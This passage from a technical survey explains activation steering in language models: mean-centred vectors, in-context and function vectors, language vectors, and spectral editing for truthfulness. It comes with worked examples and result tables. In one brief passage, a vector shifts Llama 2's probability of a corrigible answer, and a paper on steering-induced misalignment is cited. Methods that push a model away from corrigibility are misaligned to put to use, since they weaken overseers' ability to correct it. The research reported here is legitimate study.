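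| Science fiction | humankind, humanity, mankind, millennia, interstellar | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful |
| Sports | exhilar, victorious, triumph, cheering, triumphant | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful |

Without centring, the top five tokens are the same for all three genres, as expected from the example with nearly identical raw means. With centring, each list fits its genre ("sorce" and "exhilar" are fragments of longer words).

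The lowest-scoring tokens suggest that the vectors encode more than genre. At layer 1, the bottom of the centred fantasy list includes "News" and "Advertisement", and the bottom of the science fiction list includes "Reuters" and "votes". These words are common in web text, so the vectors probably point away from web journalism as well as towards fantasy or science fiction.

### Steering away from toxic comments

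For the first experiment, Jorgensen and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the first half of 95 toxic online comments and had it write the rest. They compared five conditions:

- no steering
- a centred vector from non-toxic comments
- a centred vector from 500 affectionate paragraphs by GPT-3.5
- the same affectionate vector without centring
- the "Love" minus "Hate" vector from activation addition

They added each mean-based vector at one layer, to the last token only. Two separate classifiers scored the results for toxicity and positive sentiment.

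The centred affectionate vector gave the least toxic and most positive text, ahead of both its uncentred version and "Love" minus "Hate". The choice of dataset matters, because the vector from non-toxic comments also lowered toxicity but didn't make the text much more positive. That vector would suit a developer who wants a model to stop insulting people without becoming effusive.

The comparison with activation addition is less informative, since mean-centring used 500 paragraphs while activation addition used only two words. The researchers also chose steering strengths that minimised the toxicity score and did not measure fluency. Their sample outputs suggest that fluency suffered. One continuation with the affectionate vector reads "I love you, and I love you too... You're mine forever, forever." The "Love" minus "Hate" samples are at least as incoherent, so the loss of fluency is not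 a reason to prefer activation addition.

### Changing the genre of a story

The second experiment better tests the method's main claimed advantage, that it needs no opposite dataset, because genres have no natural opposites. The researchers cut stories in half and had GPT-2 Small write 80 more tokens while they steered it towards another genre, at layer 3 with a strength of 60. They then counted word stems that occurred at least twice in one genre's stories and never in the other two.

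In all three pairings (fantasy to science fiction, sports to fantasy, and science fiction to sports), steering produced more words from the new genre and fewer from the old one. In one continuation, a young sorcerer exploring a cave of relics "picked up his lightsaber". The method also worked in at least one example with Llama 2 7B, turning a story about a boy kicking a football into one about a fairy in the garden.

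Counting words can overstate the effect, however, because a model can use a genre's vocabulary without writing in that genre. The five published continuations steered from science fiction to sports are about swords, battles, death and surges of emotion, and none describes a sport. The sports stories that GPT-3.5 wrote are full of pounding hearts and last-second victories, and the vector seems to have captured this drama but not the sport itself. The experiment also had no uncentred condition, so it shows that centred vectors can change a story's vocabulary but not how much of the change is due to centring.

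### Word tasks on GPT-J

The third experiment best isolates the effect of centring. It used function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. The simplest way to build one is to average the activations from prompts that contain worked examples of the task. The experiment compared vectors built this way with and without subtracting the mean of general text, for six tasks in GPT-J, and tested them on prompts without examples.

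At layer 15, average accuracy was 29.2% without centring and 45.7% with it. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English words into French. Accuracy on antonyms, capitalisation, past tenses and plurals improved only slightly. Plain averaging was also a weak baseline, since the more elaborate method introduced with function vectors outperformed it.

Centring improved accuracy at most layers. If it works by removing the offset, it should help most where the offset is largest, but differences in anisotropy between layers did not predict where it helped. The derivation may therefore be incomplete, even though the method works. All the scored experiments used GPT-2 Small or GPT-J, which were already old and small in 2023. The offset is much smaller in Llama 2, so the gains may not fully carry over to newer models.

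Jorgensen and colleagues also pointed out that activations have more structure than a single offset. Earlier work had found that activations form distinct clusters, which the researchers suggested future steering methods account for.

### Choosing what to subtract

General text is a convenient reference, but it differs from the target examples in many ways besides the behaviour. A closer reference would resemble them in everything else. Xenos and colleagues use the grand mean, the average of the mean activations for many different concepts, including the target. They tested it on AxBench, a benchmark in which models must work given concepts into their answers. In all three models they tested, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the grand mean did better than an ordinary difference of means whose reference was texts without any of the concepts. This suggests that centring is still useful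 in models newer than GPT-J and that the choice of reference matters.

Their full method also filters the vector to remove variation that other concepts share. Using 5 to 10 other concepts gave most of the benefit, and performance peaked at 20 and declined at 50. However, a better reference cannot correct a bias in the target examples. The vector centred on the grand mean still lost nearly half its score when most of the examples came from one cluster of topics.

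### Subtracting all the other languages

Languages are a natural case for this approach. Swahili has no opposite, but there are plenty of other languages to compare it with. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, build a vector for each language by subtracting the mean of all the others:

v = mean of target language − mean of all other languages.

The sentences are translations of one another, so their content is the same in every language and largely cancels out. Anything else the languages share, including the offset b, also cancels.

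This is mean-centring on the grand mean in another form. With K languages and equal amounts of text in each, the grand mean includes the target language with a weight of 1/K. A little algebra then gives

target − mean of the others = K/(K − 1) × (target − grand mean).

The two vectors point in the same direction, and with 11 languages the first is only 10% longer. Rescaling both to the same length makes them identical.

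*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) uses vectors of this kind to control which language a model answers in. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to translate English sentences, wrote the instructions in one language, and steered the output into another. They added the vectors to the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of directly to the activations. Autoencoders trained on many languages gave better translations than ones trained only on English, especially in Gemma.

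Direct addition to the activations can work well. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests steering into 32 languages. Its score, out of 100, combines how often the answer is in the right language with how relevant it is. Its vectors are also differences of means, but between a target and a source language. They scored 84.5 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 67.7 for an English instruction to use the target language. On Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use, the instruction scored higher, at 90.2 to the vectors' 83.1. The vectors also did badly in some languages on Llama, scoring only 32.9 for Georgian, 15.6 for Maltese and 8.5 for Tibetan. A mean taken over text in a language the model handles poorly may not give a usable direction.

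Switching a model's output language is easier than improving its answers in that language. Al Ghussin and colleagues tested whether a language vector would help Qwen2.5 72B answer questions about everyday life in places where people speak that language. The largest gain for any one place was 1.5 percentage points, no configuration gained as much as half a point on average, and scores fell for some places. Random vectors of length 1 had almost no effect on average. The language vectors had somewhat larger effects, some of them harmful, but their formula does not scale them to length 1, so the difference may come from their size as well as their direction.

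Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, had more success with a different goal, generating training examples for small text classifiers. They steered four Llama and Gemma models with one-against-the-rest vectors for 11 languages. Without worked examples in the prompt, steering raised the classifiers' average F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) by 1.7 to 3.2 points, depending on the model and layer. For these results, they chose the best steering strength for each language and task on separate validation data. Improvements were less common with one strength for all languages.

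Despite these gains, a model judge's ratings of the steered text for fluency, use of the right language and fit to its label fell in about two thirds of cases. In the largest Llama model, steering at an early layer cut all three ratings by about 10%, so a vector meant to strengthen a language made the model slightly worse at keeping to that language. The right steering strength also varied widely between models. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the Gemma models stayed stable at a strength of 100, while the Llama models, tested only at strengths of 1 to 4, often produced repetitive or empty text towards the top of that range.

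A fixed vector also shifts activations that already encode the target language. Michaelov and colleagues instead train a linear probe to detect the target language, then make the smallest edit to the activation that raises the probe's probability to a chosen level. They leave the activation unchanged if it already reaches that level. This method did at least as well as a difference of means in most of the eight models they tested, and it needed much less tuning.

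## In-context vectors tested against function vectors

A language model can often pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" it will usually write "dirty", without being told to give opposites and without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and the examples are called demonstrations. A prompt with no demonstrations is zero-shot. Demonstrations take up space in the prompt, and the model has to process them again for every new request. In 2023 several groups therefore tried to extract a vector from the demonstrations once and use it in their place.

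Sheng Liu and colleagues proposed in-context vectors, which come from differences between a model's activations on paired texts, while function vectors come from a handful of attention heads. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) tested both on the same tasks in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* and found that each method did well on the tasks where the other did badly.

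### How an in-context vector is built

The in-context vector method starts from contrastive pairs of texts. If the goal is to make a model less toxic, each pair consists of a toxic sentence and a polite rewrite. The method compares the model's activations on the two texts and reduces the differences across pairs to a single direction, which *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes as their first principal component. It then adds this vector to the residual stream at every layer and token position, whereas contrastive activation addition edits one layer and only the tokens after the prompt.

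Brumley and colleagues followed this procedure but varied the number of pairs and the steering strength. For tasks with no natural unwanted text, such as naming capitals, they paired each question and its correct answer with the same question followed by a random string of one to five words.

### When the average and the principal direction disagree

Contrastive activation addition averages the differences, and their average can point well away from the principal direction. In the earlier four-pair example, the differences are (−2, −0.5), (−2, 0.5), (0, −2.5) and (0, −1.5), and their average is (−1, −1).

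The principal direction depends on whether we measure spread from zero or from the average. If we measure from zero, the squared first coordinates add up to 8, the squared second coordinates add up to 9, and the products of the two coordinates cancel. The principal direction is therefore (0, 1), which lies along the correction for the second group and does nothing useful for the first. It is also sensitive to small changes in the differences. If the third difference were (0, −2), the second sum would drop to 6.75 and the principal direction would become (1, 0).

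Measuring from the average means first subtracting the average, (−1, −1), from each difference, which leaves (−1, 0.5), (−1, 1.5), (1, −1.5) and (1, −0.5). These vary most along (0.66, −0.75), which has a cosine similarity of 0.06 with the average. Subtracting the average removed the shift the pairs shared, so the largest remaining variation is the contrast between the two groups.

A principal direction also has no sign, since (0, 1) and (0, −1) describe the same line. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, projects the wanted and unwanted activations onto the direction and reverses it if the unwanted ones score higher. Here that gives the correct direction, (0, −1). One of its two options, "Center PCA", subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members. Despite the name, this is equivalent to measuring the differences from zero, because each pair becomes plus and minus half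 its difference.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that the average is the best fixed shift in one specific sense. If d is the difference for a pair and m is the average difference, then for any steering vector v

mean of ‖d − v‖² = mean of ‖d − m‖² + ‖m − v‖².

The left side is the average squared distance between a steered unwanted activation and its wanted partner. Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = m. In the example, the error is 4.25 without steering and 2.25 with the average. At its best length, the direction (0, −1) gives 3.25 and the centred principal direction gives 4.24, barely below the error without steering.

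The theorem concerns distances between activations, not the text a model writes, so Im and Li also tested it on seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. The probability of the corrigible answer was 85.7% when they added the averaged vector and 24.3% when they subtracted it. With the principal direction of the differences, the corresponding probabilities were 64.3% and 51.5%. On multiple-choice questions, the averaged vector did best for all seven behaviours, whether added or subtracted. In free text, it did best for four, and a vector from a trained classifier did best for the other three.

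Part of this gap may come from steering strength, because the principal directions had length 1 and a multiplier of at most 3, while the averaged vector kept its natural length. Direction was also a problem, since a plot of the corrigibility activations showed wanted and unwanted examples differing almost at right angles to the principal direction. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) avoids the difference in length by rescaling its combination of principal directions to match the length of the mean-difference vector.

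### How a function vector is built

An attention block consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream. GPT-J has 448 heads, 16 in each of its 28 layers. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads that carry information about which task the demonstrations show. Their method has five steps.

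1. Run the model on many prompts with correct demonstrations of a task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Make uninformative prompts by shuffling the answers, so that "hot" might go with "small".
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The rise in the probability of the correct answer is that head's causal indirect effect.
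4. Average this effect over many tasks and prompts, and keep the heads with the largest effects (10 in GPT-J and 20 of the 1,024 in Llama 2 7B).
5. Add together those heads' average outputs for the task. The sum is the function vector, and it goes into the residual stream about a third of the way through the model.

Over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and plurals, the function vectors raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. Vectors made by averaging the whole activation at a layer, without selecting heads, raised it to only 9.5%, though mean-centring improves this simpler kind of vector. In Llama 2 70B, function vectors raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly after ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of the model's in-context learning the vector recovers.

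The vector seems to trigger a computation in later layers instead of supplying the answer itself, since the antonym vector pushes different words towards different answers and function vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers. Function vectors can also be combined. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the one for giving the capital of the first country and subtracted the one for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, the model named the last country's capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% after ten demonstrations. The same arithmetic gave only 6% accuracy for translating the last word into French.

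### The comparison on Llama 2

Brumley and colleagues mainly used Llama 2-Chat 7B. Four of their tasks require a specific answer: antonyms, synonyms, capital cities and capitalising a word. An answer counted as correct if its first word matched. The other two tasks require a change of tone, from toxic to harmless or from negative to positive, and classifiers judged the results. To detect repetitive text, they also measured generation entropy, which falls as a text repeats two- and three-word sequences.

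Function vectors outperformed in-context vectors on all four tasks with specific answers, but in-context vectors did better on both tone tasks. The table gives success rates, with generation entropy in brackets, for three tasks. The detoxification figures come from the base version of Llama 2 7B.

| Task | Unsteered | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word | 28.8% (3.23) | 97.1% (3.26) | 66.5% (3.21) |
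| Detoxify | 67.2% (3.49) | 40.5% (3.06) | 96.2% (2.74) |
| Make negative text positive | 23.8% (3.52) | 15.4% (3.45) | 86.5% (2.37) |

The two high scores for tone overstate what in-context vectors achieved. They come from pairs in a question-and-answer format, which often made the model produce broken text. Given one toxic sentence, a different model, Pythia, produced only line breaks and repeated answer labels. The researchers excluded outputs with an entropy of 2.0 or less from the success rate, and counted a vector only if at least 60% of its outputs passed this filter. When they used plain sentence pairs, as Liu and colleagues had, the text became much more fluent and the steering somewhat weaker, though in-context vectors still beat function vectors on both tone tasks.

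The format had the opposite effect on capitalisation. Plain pairs gave 25.9%, slightly below the unsteered model, while question-and-answer pairs gave 66.5%. Vectors also had very different effects on sentiment depending on which demonstrations the researchers drew, even with the same number of demonstrations and the same steering strength.

The classifiers also measure tone, not meaning. Given a complaint about a car rental company's prices and clueless staff, the steered model wrote "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff, highly recommended!" This counts as a success on the sentiment task but would be useless to a developer who wanted a politer version of the complaint.

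The comparison slightly favored in-context vectors. Brumley and colleagues reported the best in-context vector for each task after trying different strengths and numbers of pairs, but used function vectors at one fixed strength because their attempts to vary it produced incoherent text. Wins for function vectors are therefore more convincing than wins for in-context vectors.

Adding function vectors at a later middle layer, instead of layer 11, improved their average performance on the tone tasks by 10.36%, and adding them at two middle layers improved it by up to 21.36%. Function vectors therefore contain some information about tone, and their poor result comes partly from where the researchers added them. On the tasks with specific answers, every change of layer made function vectors perform worse. Fluency began to collapse when the researchers added them at more than two layers. In-context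 vectors became less effective on every task when restricted to one, two or four middle layers.

Function vectors work for capitals but not for detoxification. To explain the difference, Brumley and colleagues summed the causal indirect effects of the top 20 heads for each task. The sum was high for capitals and low for detoxification, and it closely tracked how well the function vectors worked. They suggest that a few heads carry a precise task, while a broad change in behaviour involves much more of the model. This is plausible, but the measure may favour precise tasks because it tracks the probability of a specific correct answer, and a polite rewrite can begin in many ways.

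In-context vectors often needed a high steering strength to have a noticeable effect, and the strength at which text became incoherent varied widely between tasks, so no single setting worked for all of them. The best vectors from the main experiment affected fluency only slightly, but finding them required a separate search for each task.

Both kinds of vector also lost accuracy when the question appeared inside an ordinary sentence. Function vectors still clearly outperformed the unsteered model on all four tasks with specific answers, but in-context vectors kept their effect on some and lost nearly all of it on others.

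### In-context vectors on newer models

In *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) used in-context vectors as a baseline for their own method. They tested three models on multiple-choice questions about truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (Toxigen) and social bias (BBQ). Each cell gives the three accuracies in that order, in per cent. Inference-time intervention (ITI) is an older method that steers selected attention heads.

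| Model | Unsteered | Demonstrations in the prompt | In-context vector | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.9 / 48.1 / 51.8 | 55.3 / 51.3 / 56.5 | 55.2 / 53.6 / 54.9 | 52.7 / 52.6 / 53.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Chat | 51.2 / 50.0 / 53.1 | 54.5 / 55.4 / 57.2 | 56.4 / 53.0 / 56.9 | 52.6 / 52.1 / 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.1 / 52.3 / 56.7 | 57.1 / 55.7 / 58.3 | 59.9 / 56.8 / 59.9 | 58.1 / 58.2 / 59.7 |

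In-context vectors improved all nine scores by 3 to 6 points and beat ITI on eight. They beat demonstrations in the prompt on five scores and did worse on four, so they roughly matched demonstrations overall. That is a reasonable result, since they also make the prompt shorter.

The gains are far smaller than the jump from 67% to 96% on detoxification, partly because these tests involve picking the best of several given answers, while detoxification involves writing harmless text. The new method, which learns how strongly to steer each token for each attribute, scored higher than in-context vectors on all nine.

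In-context vectors and demonstrations also performed almost equally well on free-text answers. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1's answers on TruthfulQA were closer to true reference answers than to false ones. The rate was 43.5% with in-context vectors, 43.6% with demonstrations and 41.6% with ITI.

### How far a task vector carries over

Todd and colleagues described function vectors as robust to changes of context. Across 20 other prompt templates with different labels and separators, adding the vectors still raised GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. But all these templates asked for an open answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared three formats in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, using open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

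Function vectors for the same concept, such as antonyms, were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from one question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across different concepts. Much of a function vector therefore encodes the format of the demonstrations.

Opiełka and colleagues showed the effect on the output using prompts that mixed antonyms and French translations. Given "salty", the unsteered model favoured the French translation. Adding an antonym vector taken from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. With a vector from French questions, the model favoured the beginnings of French antonyms. A vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

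The researchers then built "concept vectors" from a different set of heads, choosing those whose outputs were similar for the same concept regardless of format. These vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases. But they had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts, so they can strengthen a task the prompt already suggests but cannot introduce one. Ye and colleagues found a similar gap in contrastive steering, where the activations that best encoded a behaviour already in the text were poor at producing it elsewhere.

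A task vector is simpler than either of the other two kinds of vector. It is the activation at the last arrow of a prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", and it replaces the activation at the arrow in a new prompt, such as "dark →". In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that a task vector acts like one demonstration blended from all those in the original prompt, which would limit what it can express.

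They derived this limit in a simplified transformer with linear attention, where a single demonstration lets the model learn only a rule of the form W = uvᵀ. Such a rule turns any input x into a multiple of the fixed vector u. If the rule must turn x into y and y back into x, both are multiples of u, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the rule twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1, and the rule can only copy x or reverse its sign.

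Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama 7B with tasks that run in both directions, such as switching the case of any letter. With ten demonstrations, the model reached 100% accuracy. The task vector scored 91% when all letters went from lower to upper case and 99% in reverse, but only 55% when the prompt mixed the two. The output was usually the right letter, but often in the wrong case. As predicted, copying and antonyms were exceptions, with task vector accuracies of 98% and 73%.

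Letter case is the clearest test because, for translation and verb forms, accuracy with ordinary demonstrations also fell when the directions were mixed. In prompts with several demonstrations, replacing the activations at every arrow helped only a little. With four demonstrations in Llama 13B, accuracy on tasks in both directions rose from 70.4% with one vector to 72.5%.

Saglam and colleagues tested in-context vectors and function vectors on a small GPT-2 model trained to infer numerical functions from examples. The model's predictions got worse when prompts were longer than any in training, and neither kind of vector restored its accuracy. Learning a separate weight for every attention head worked better but, unlike the simpler vectors, requires training.

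## Spectral editing of activations: projecting instead of adding

Most of the methods so far add the same vector to every activation, however much of the behaviour that activation already contains. *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method, SEA, that projects activations instead. A projection keeps the part of an activation that lies along certain directions and discards the rest, so the amount it removes depends on how large the activation's component is along the discarded directions. SEA chooses its directions by measuring how a model's ordinary activations vary together with its activations on wanted and unwanted answers.

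### Cross-covariance and singular value decomposition

Two quantities covary if they tend to rise and fall together. Their covariance is the average product of their deviations from their means. Suppose that over four examples one entry of a first activation is 1, −1, 2 and −2, and one entry of a second activation is 2, −2, 4 and −4. Both means are 0, so the products are 2, 2, 8 and 8, and the covariance is 5. If the second entry were 2, 2, −2 and −2, the products would be 2, −2, −4 and 4, and the covariance would be 0.

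A cross-covariance matrix lists the covariance for every pairing of an entry from the first activation with an entry from the second. In Llama 2 7B, where an activation has 4,096 entries, the matrix has nearly 17 million numbers. Singular value decomposition (SVD) turns it into a ranked list of directions. It writes any matrix A as

A = UΣVᵀ,

where the columns of U are directions for the first activation, the columns of V are directions for the second, and Σ holds one number for each pair of columns, called a singular value. The first pair consists of the two directions along which the activations covary most, and the first singular value is the size of that covariance. The second pair covaries most among directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on down the list.

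### From demonstrations to an edit

Spectral editing has five steps.

1. For each of n questions, run the model on the question with no answer supplied, with a wanted answer, and with an unwanted answer. Record the last token's activation each time. Call these the neutral activation h_i, the wanted activation w_i and the unwanted activation u_i.
2. Compute two cross-covariance matrices, Ω⁺ = (1/n) Σ h_i w_iᵀ and Ω⁻ = (1/n) Σ h_i u_iᵀ.
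3. Apply SVD to both. Square the singular values and divide by their total, which gives each direction a share. From Ω⁺, keep the fewest top directions whose shares add up to a threshold K. From Ω⁻, discard the top directions that reach K and keep the others.
4. When the model processes new text, project each activation z onto both sets of kept directions. If U⁺ and U⁻ hold those directions as columns, the projections are z⁺ = U⁺U⁺ᵀz and z⁻ = U⁻U⁻ᵀz.
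5. Add z⁺ and z⁻, then rescale each coordinate so that its typical size over the text is the same as before the edit.

The first three steps happen once and took about two and a half minutes for 21 layers of Llama 2 7B. The last two steps apply to every token in the final L layers, where L is a setting. The edit acts on the output of each layer's feed-forward block, not on the residual stream itself.

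The formulas in step 2 assume that each group of activations has a mean of zero, as it would after mean-centring, so they don't use the difference of means that contrastive activation addition uses. They depend on which neutral activation is paired with which answer, so shuffling the pairs would change the matrices.

In a two-dimensional example, Ω⁺ is the diagonal matrix diag(3, 1), Ω⁻ is diag(1, 3), and the threshold K is 90%. The singular values of Ω⁺ are 3 for the first axis and 1 for the second. Their squares are 9 and 1, so the first axis accounts for 90% of their sum, which meets the threshold, and the method keeps only that axis. In Ω⁻ the second axis accounts for 90%, so the method discards it and keeps the first. Each projection therefore turns the activation (2, 2) into (2, 0).

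Their sum is (4, 0), and rescaling brings the first coordinate back to 2. The second coordinate stays at 0, so the edit has removed everything along the axis that varied with the unwanted answers. (Strictly, the rescaling formula divides by zero here, but the kept directions in a real model do not line up exactly with the coordinates.)

The two projections agree in this example, but they will often disagree. A direction that reflects the question's topic probably covaries strongly with both kinds of answer, so the first projection keeps it and the second removes it. When the two sets of directions line up, adding the projections doubles whatever varies mainly with wanted answers, removes whatever varies mainly with unwanted ones, and leaves everything else unchanged.

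The exact rescaling factor for coordinate i is

√(Σ_t z_i(t)²) / √(Σ_t (z⁺_i(t) + z⁻_i(t))²),

where the sums run over the tokens t of the text. This preserves the total squared length of the activations over the whole text, whereas a rotation preserves the length of each one. But it can also undo some of the projection. Suppose both projections keep only the direction (1, 1), and the text has two tokens, with activations (4, 0) and (1, 1). The sums of the projections are (4, 4) and (2, 2). Rescaling multiplies the first coordinate by 0.92 and the second by 0.22, giving (3.69, 0.89) and (1.84, 0.45), which no longer lie along (1, 1).

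### Truthfulness in Llama 2

Qiu and colleagues first tested the method on TruthfulQA, which has 817 test questions and no training questions, so they took demonstrations from HaluEval, a collection of questions that each come with a factual and a hallucinated answer. (An appendix names a different dataset, but the main text and the file names in their released code both point to HaluEval.) However, they chose the threshold and the number of layers by cross-validation on TruthfulQA itself.

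The evaluation used two multiple-choice scores. MC1 is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the best answer a higher probability than any other option. MC2 compares the total probability of the true answers with that of the false ones.

One of the baselines was inference-time intervention (ITI), which *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes. ITI records the output of every head on truthful and untruthful answers and trains a linear classifier on each head to distinguish the two kinds of answer. Many of the classifiers do little better than guessing, and steering those heads would only add noise, so ITI keeps the heads with the most accurate classifiers. For each of these heads, it computes the difference of means, scales it to length 1, and multiplies it by a strength α and by the standard deviation of the head's activations. It adds the result to the head's output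 during generation.

The other baselines in the table are LoRA fine-tuning on the same demonstrations and two methods that adjust the output probabilities, DoLa and induce-then-contrast decoding (ICD). DoLa contrasts the predictions of different layers, and ICD contrasts the model's predictions with those of a copy prompted to hallucinate.

| Method on Llama 2 Chat 7B | MC1 | MC2 | Seconds per sample |
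|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.96 | 54.68 | 4.90 |
| LoRA, 2,000 demonstrations | 35.01 | 54.24 | 5.04 |
| ITI | 37.01 | 54.66 | 5.82 |
| DoLa | 32.97 | 60.84 | 5.60 |
| ICD | 37.87 | 57.77 | 9.67 |
| Spectral editing, last 4 layers | 38.31 | 55.27 | 5.08 |
| Spectral editing, last 21 layers | 39.41 | 57.15 | 5.93 |

Spectral editing has the highest MC1. The improvement from 36.96 to 39.41 is 20 more questions answered correctly out of 817, and it passed a paired significance test. DoLa and ICD both have a higher MC2, although the paper describes its method as the best on the multiple-choice track overall. Some of the baseline figures come from an earlier paper, so the methods may not all have been tuned equally carefully.

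The introduction to both the first and final versions of the paper wrongly pairs the score of 39.41 with a slowdown of only 3.67%. That slowdown is for the configuration that edits four layers, which scores 38.31. The configuration that scores 39.41 takes 5.93 seconds instead of 4.90, a slowdown of 21%, slightly more than ITI's 19%. A developer therefore has to choose between the best accuracy and the 3.67% slowdown.

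For comparison, *LinEAS* (2025) reports gains of up to almost 5 points on MC1, though on other models, for two later methods that use 1,024 examples to learn how to transform activations.

The gain is much smaller when Llama 2 writes its own answers. Qiu and colleagues used two trained classifiers to judge whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. Without editing, 33.3% of answers were both. Editing 21 layers raised this to 33.7%, and editing four layers raised it to 35.3%. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) calculated that even all 817 questions are too few to reliably detect a 2-point effect on open-ended answers. LoRA lowered the multiple-choice scores but reached over 42% on this measure, mainly because more than 90% of its answers were informative.

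The 2.45-point gain on MC1 in Llama 2 7B is a best case, because the other five models improved much less. The gains were 0.3 points in Llama 2 13B, 0.1 in Llama 2 70B (about one more correct answer), 0.3 and 0.8 in two Gemma models, and 0.6 in Mistral 7B. MC2 fell slightly in the two larger Llama models.

### Which parts of the method matter

Qiu and colleagues removed or changed one part of the method at a time, again on Llama 2 Chat 7B.

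| Version | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 39.41 | 57.15 |
| Only the projection from wanted answers | 26.56 | 53.32 |
| Only the projection from unwanted answers | 34.88 | 52.61 |
| Average of the two projections, no rescaling | 35.86 | 54.01 |
| Last three layers only | 38.43 | 55.77 |
| First three layers only | 36.23 | 54.56 |
| Wanted and unwanted swapped | 35.13 | 53.38 |
| Mean over all tokens, not the last token | 36.96 | 54.55 |

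Either projection alone makes the model worse than no editing, partly because there are fewer demonstrations than directions. A cross-covariance matrix built from n demonstrations has at most n nonzero singular values. With 2,000 demonstrations, the projection from wanted answers can therefore keep at most 2,000 of the 4,096 directions, and it deletes the rest even if they have nothing to do with truthfulness. The projection from unwanted answers keeps all the directions that the demonstrations don't cover but deletes most of the ones they do cover, so each projection keeps directions that the other deletes.

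Swapping the roles of wanted and unwanted answers lowered MC1 to 35.13. Qiu and colleagues take the fall below the unedited score as proof that the projections capture truthful and untruthful behaviour. That fall alone is weak evidence, since using only one of the projections lowered the score even more. Comparing the swapped version with the full method gives stronger evidence, because the two differ only in how the demonstrations are labelled and the correctly labelled version scores 4.3 points higher.

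The choice of layers is unusual because vector addition tends to work best in the middle of a model, while spectral editing works better at the end than at the beginning. Qiu and colleagues measured how strongly each layer's activations covary with the labels "truthful" and "hallucinated". The covariance was strongest in the last layers of most models, though in Gemma it was strong at both ends. These results fit their choice, but they did not test editing only the middle layers.

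Averaging over all tokens removed the benefit entirely. The prompts contain six worked examples and the answers are short, so most of the tokens come before the answer. A token cannot attend to later ones, so the activations at those positions are identical in the wanted and unwanted versions, and they outweigh the few that differ in the average. For contrastive vectors, however, Ye and colleagues found that averaging over the prompt and answer worked better than using the last token, so the best choice seems to depend on the method and the length of the answers.

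In tests that edited one to five layers, performance rose with the threshold K up to about 99.5% and then fell. A higher threshold keeps more of what varies with wanted answers but eventually lets in noise, and it also deletes more useful information from the other projection.

Spectral editing improved both MC1 and accuracy on a bias test with as few as 25 demonstrations, and more demonstrations generally helped. The same limit on singular values may explain why using so few demonstrations does no great harm. With 25 demonstrations, one projection keeps at most 25 directions and the other removes at most 25, so their sum leaves nearly all of the 4,096 directions unchanged, apart from the rescaling. Other methods can fail with this little data. In *LinEAS*, a method that learns a separate linear transformation for each entry of an activation was given only 32 examples, and it made two Qwen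 models less truthful than they were without steering and ruined a Gemma model's MMLU score.

### The nonlinear version

A projection can separate wanted from unwanted behaviour only if they vary along different directions. When Qiu and colleagues plotted Llama 2's activations, truthful and hallucinated answers formed partly separate clusters, but biased and unbiased answers did not. They therefore added a nonlinear version. It passes every entry of the activation through a function φ, does all the spectral editing on the transformed values, and then applies the inverse of φ to return to ordinary activations. They tried three functions:

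- the squared exponential, exp(−z²/2s²), where s is a chosen width
- the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z), which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1
- the exponential linear unit (ELU), which leaves positive numbers alone and flattens negative ones towards a lower limit

Applying the inverse does not recover the original activation, for two reasons. The squared exponential gives the same result for z and −z, so the sign is lost. With s = 1, for example, both 2 and −2 become about 0.135. The published inverse formula also lacks a square root, so it would turn 0.135 into 4 instead of 2. The activation would therefore change even if the projections did nothing.

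The second problem is that a projection can produce values outside φ's range. Tanh, for example, only outputs values between -1 and 1, so it has no inverse at 1.3 or 1.7. The method replaces both with the nearest valid value, just below 1, so they map back to the same number. Qiu and colleagues call this modified inverse a pseudo-inverse and blame it for the nonlinear version's side effects.

### Bias: what the BBQ results measure

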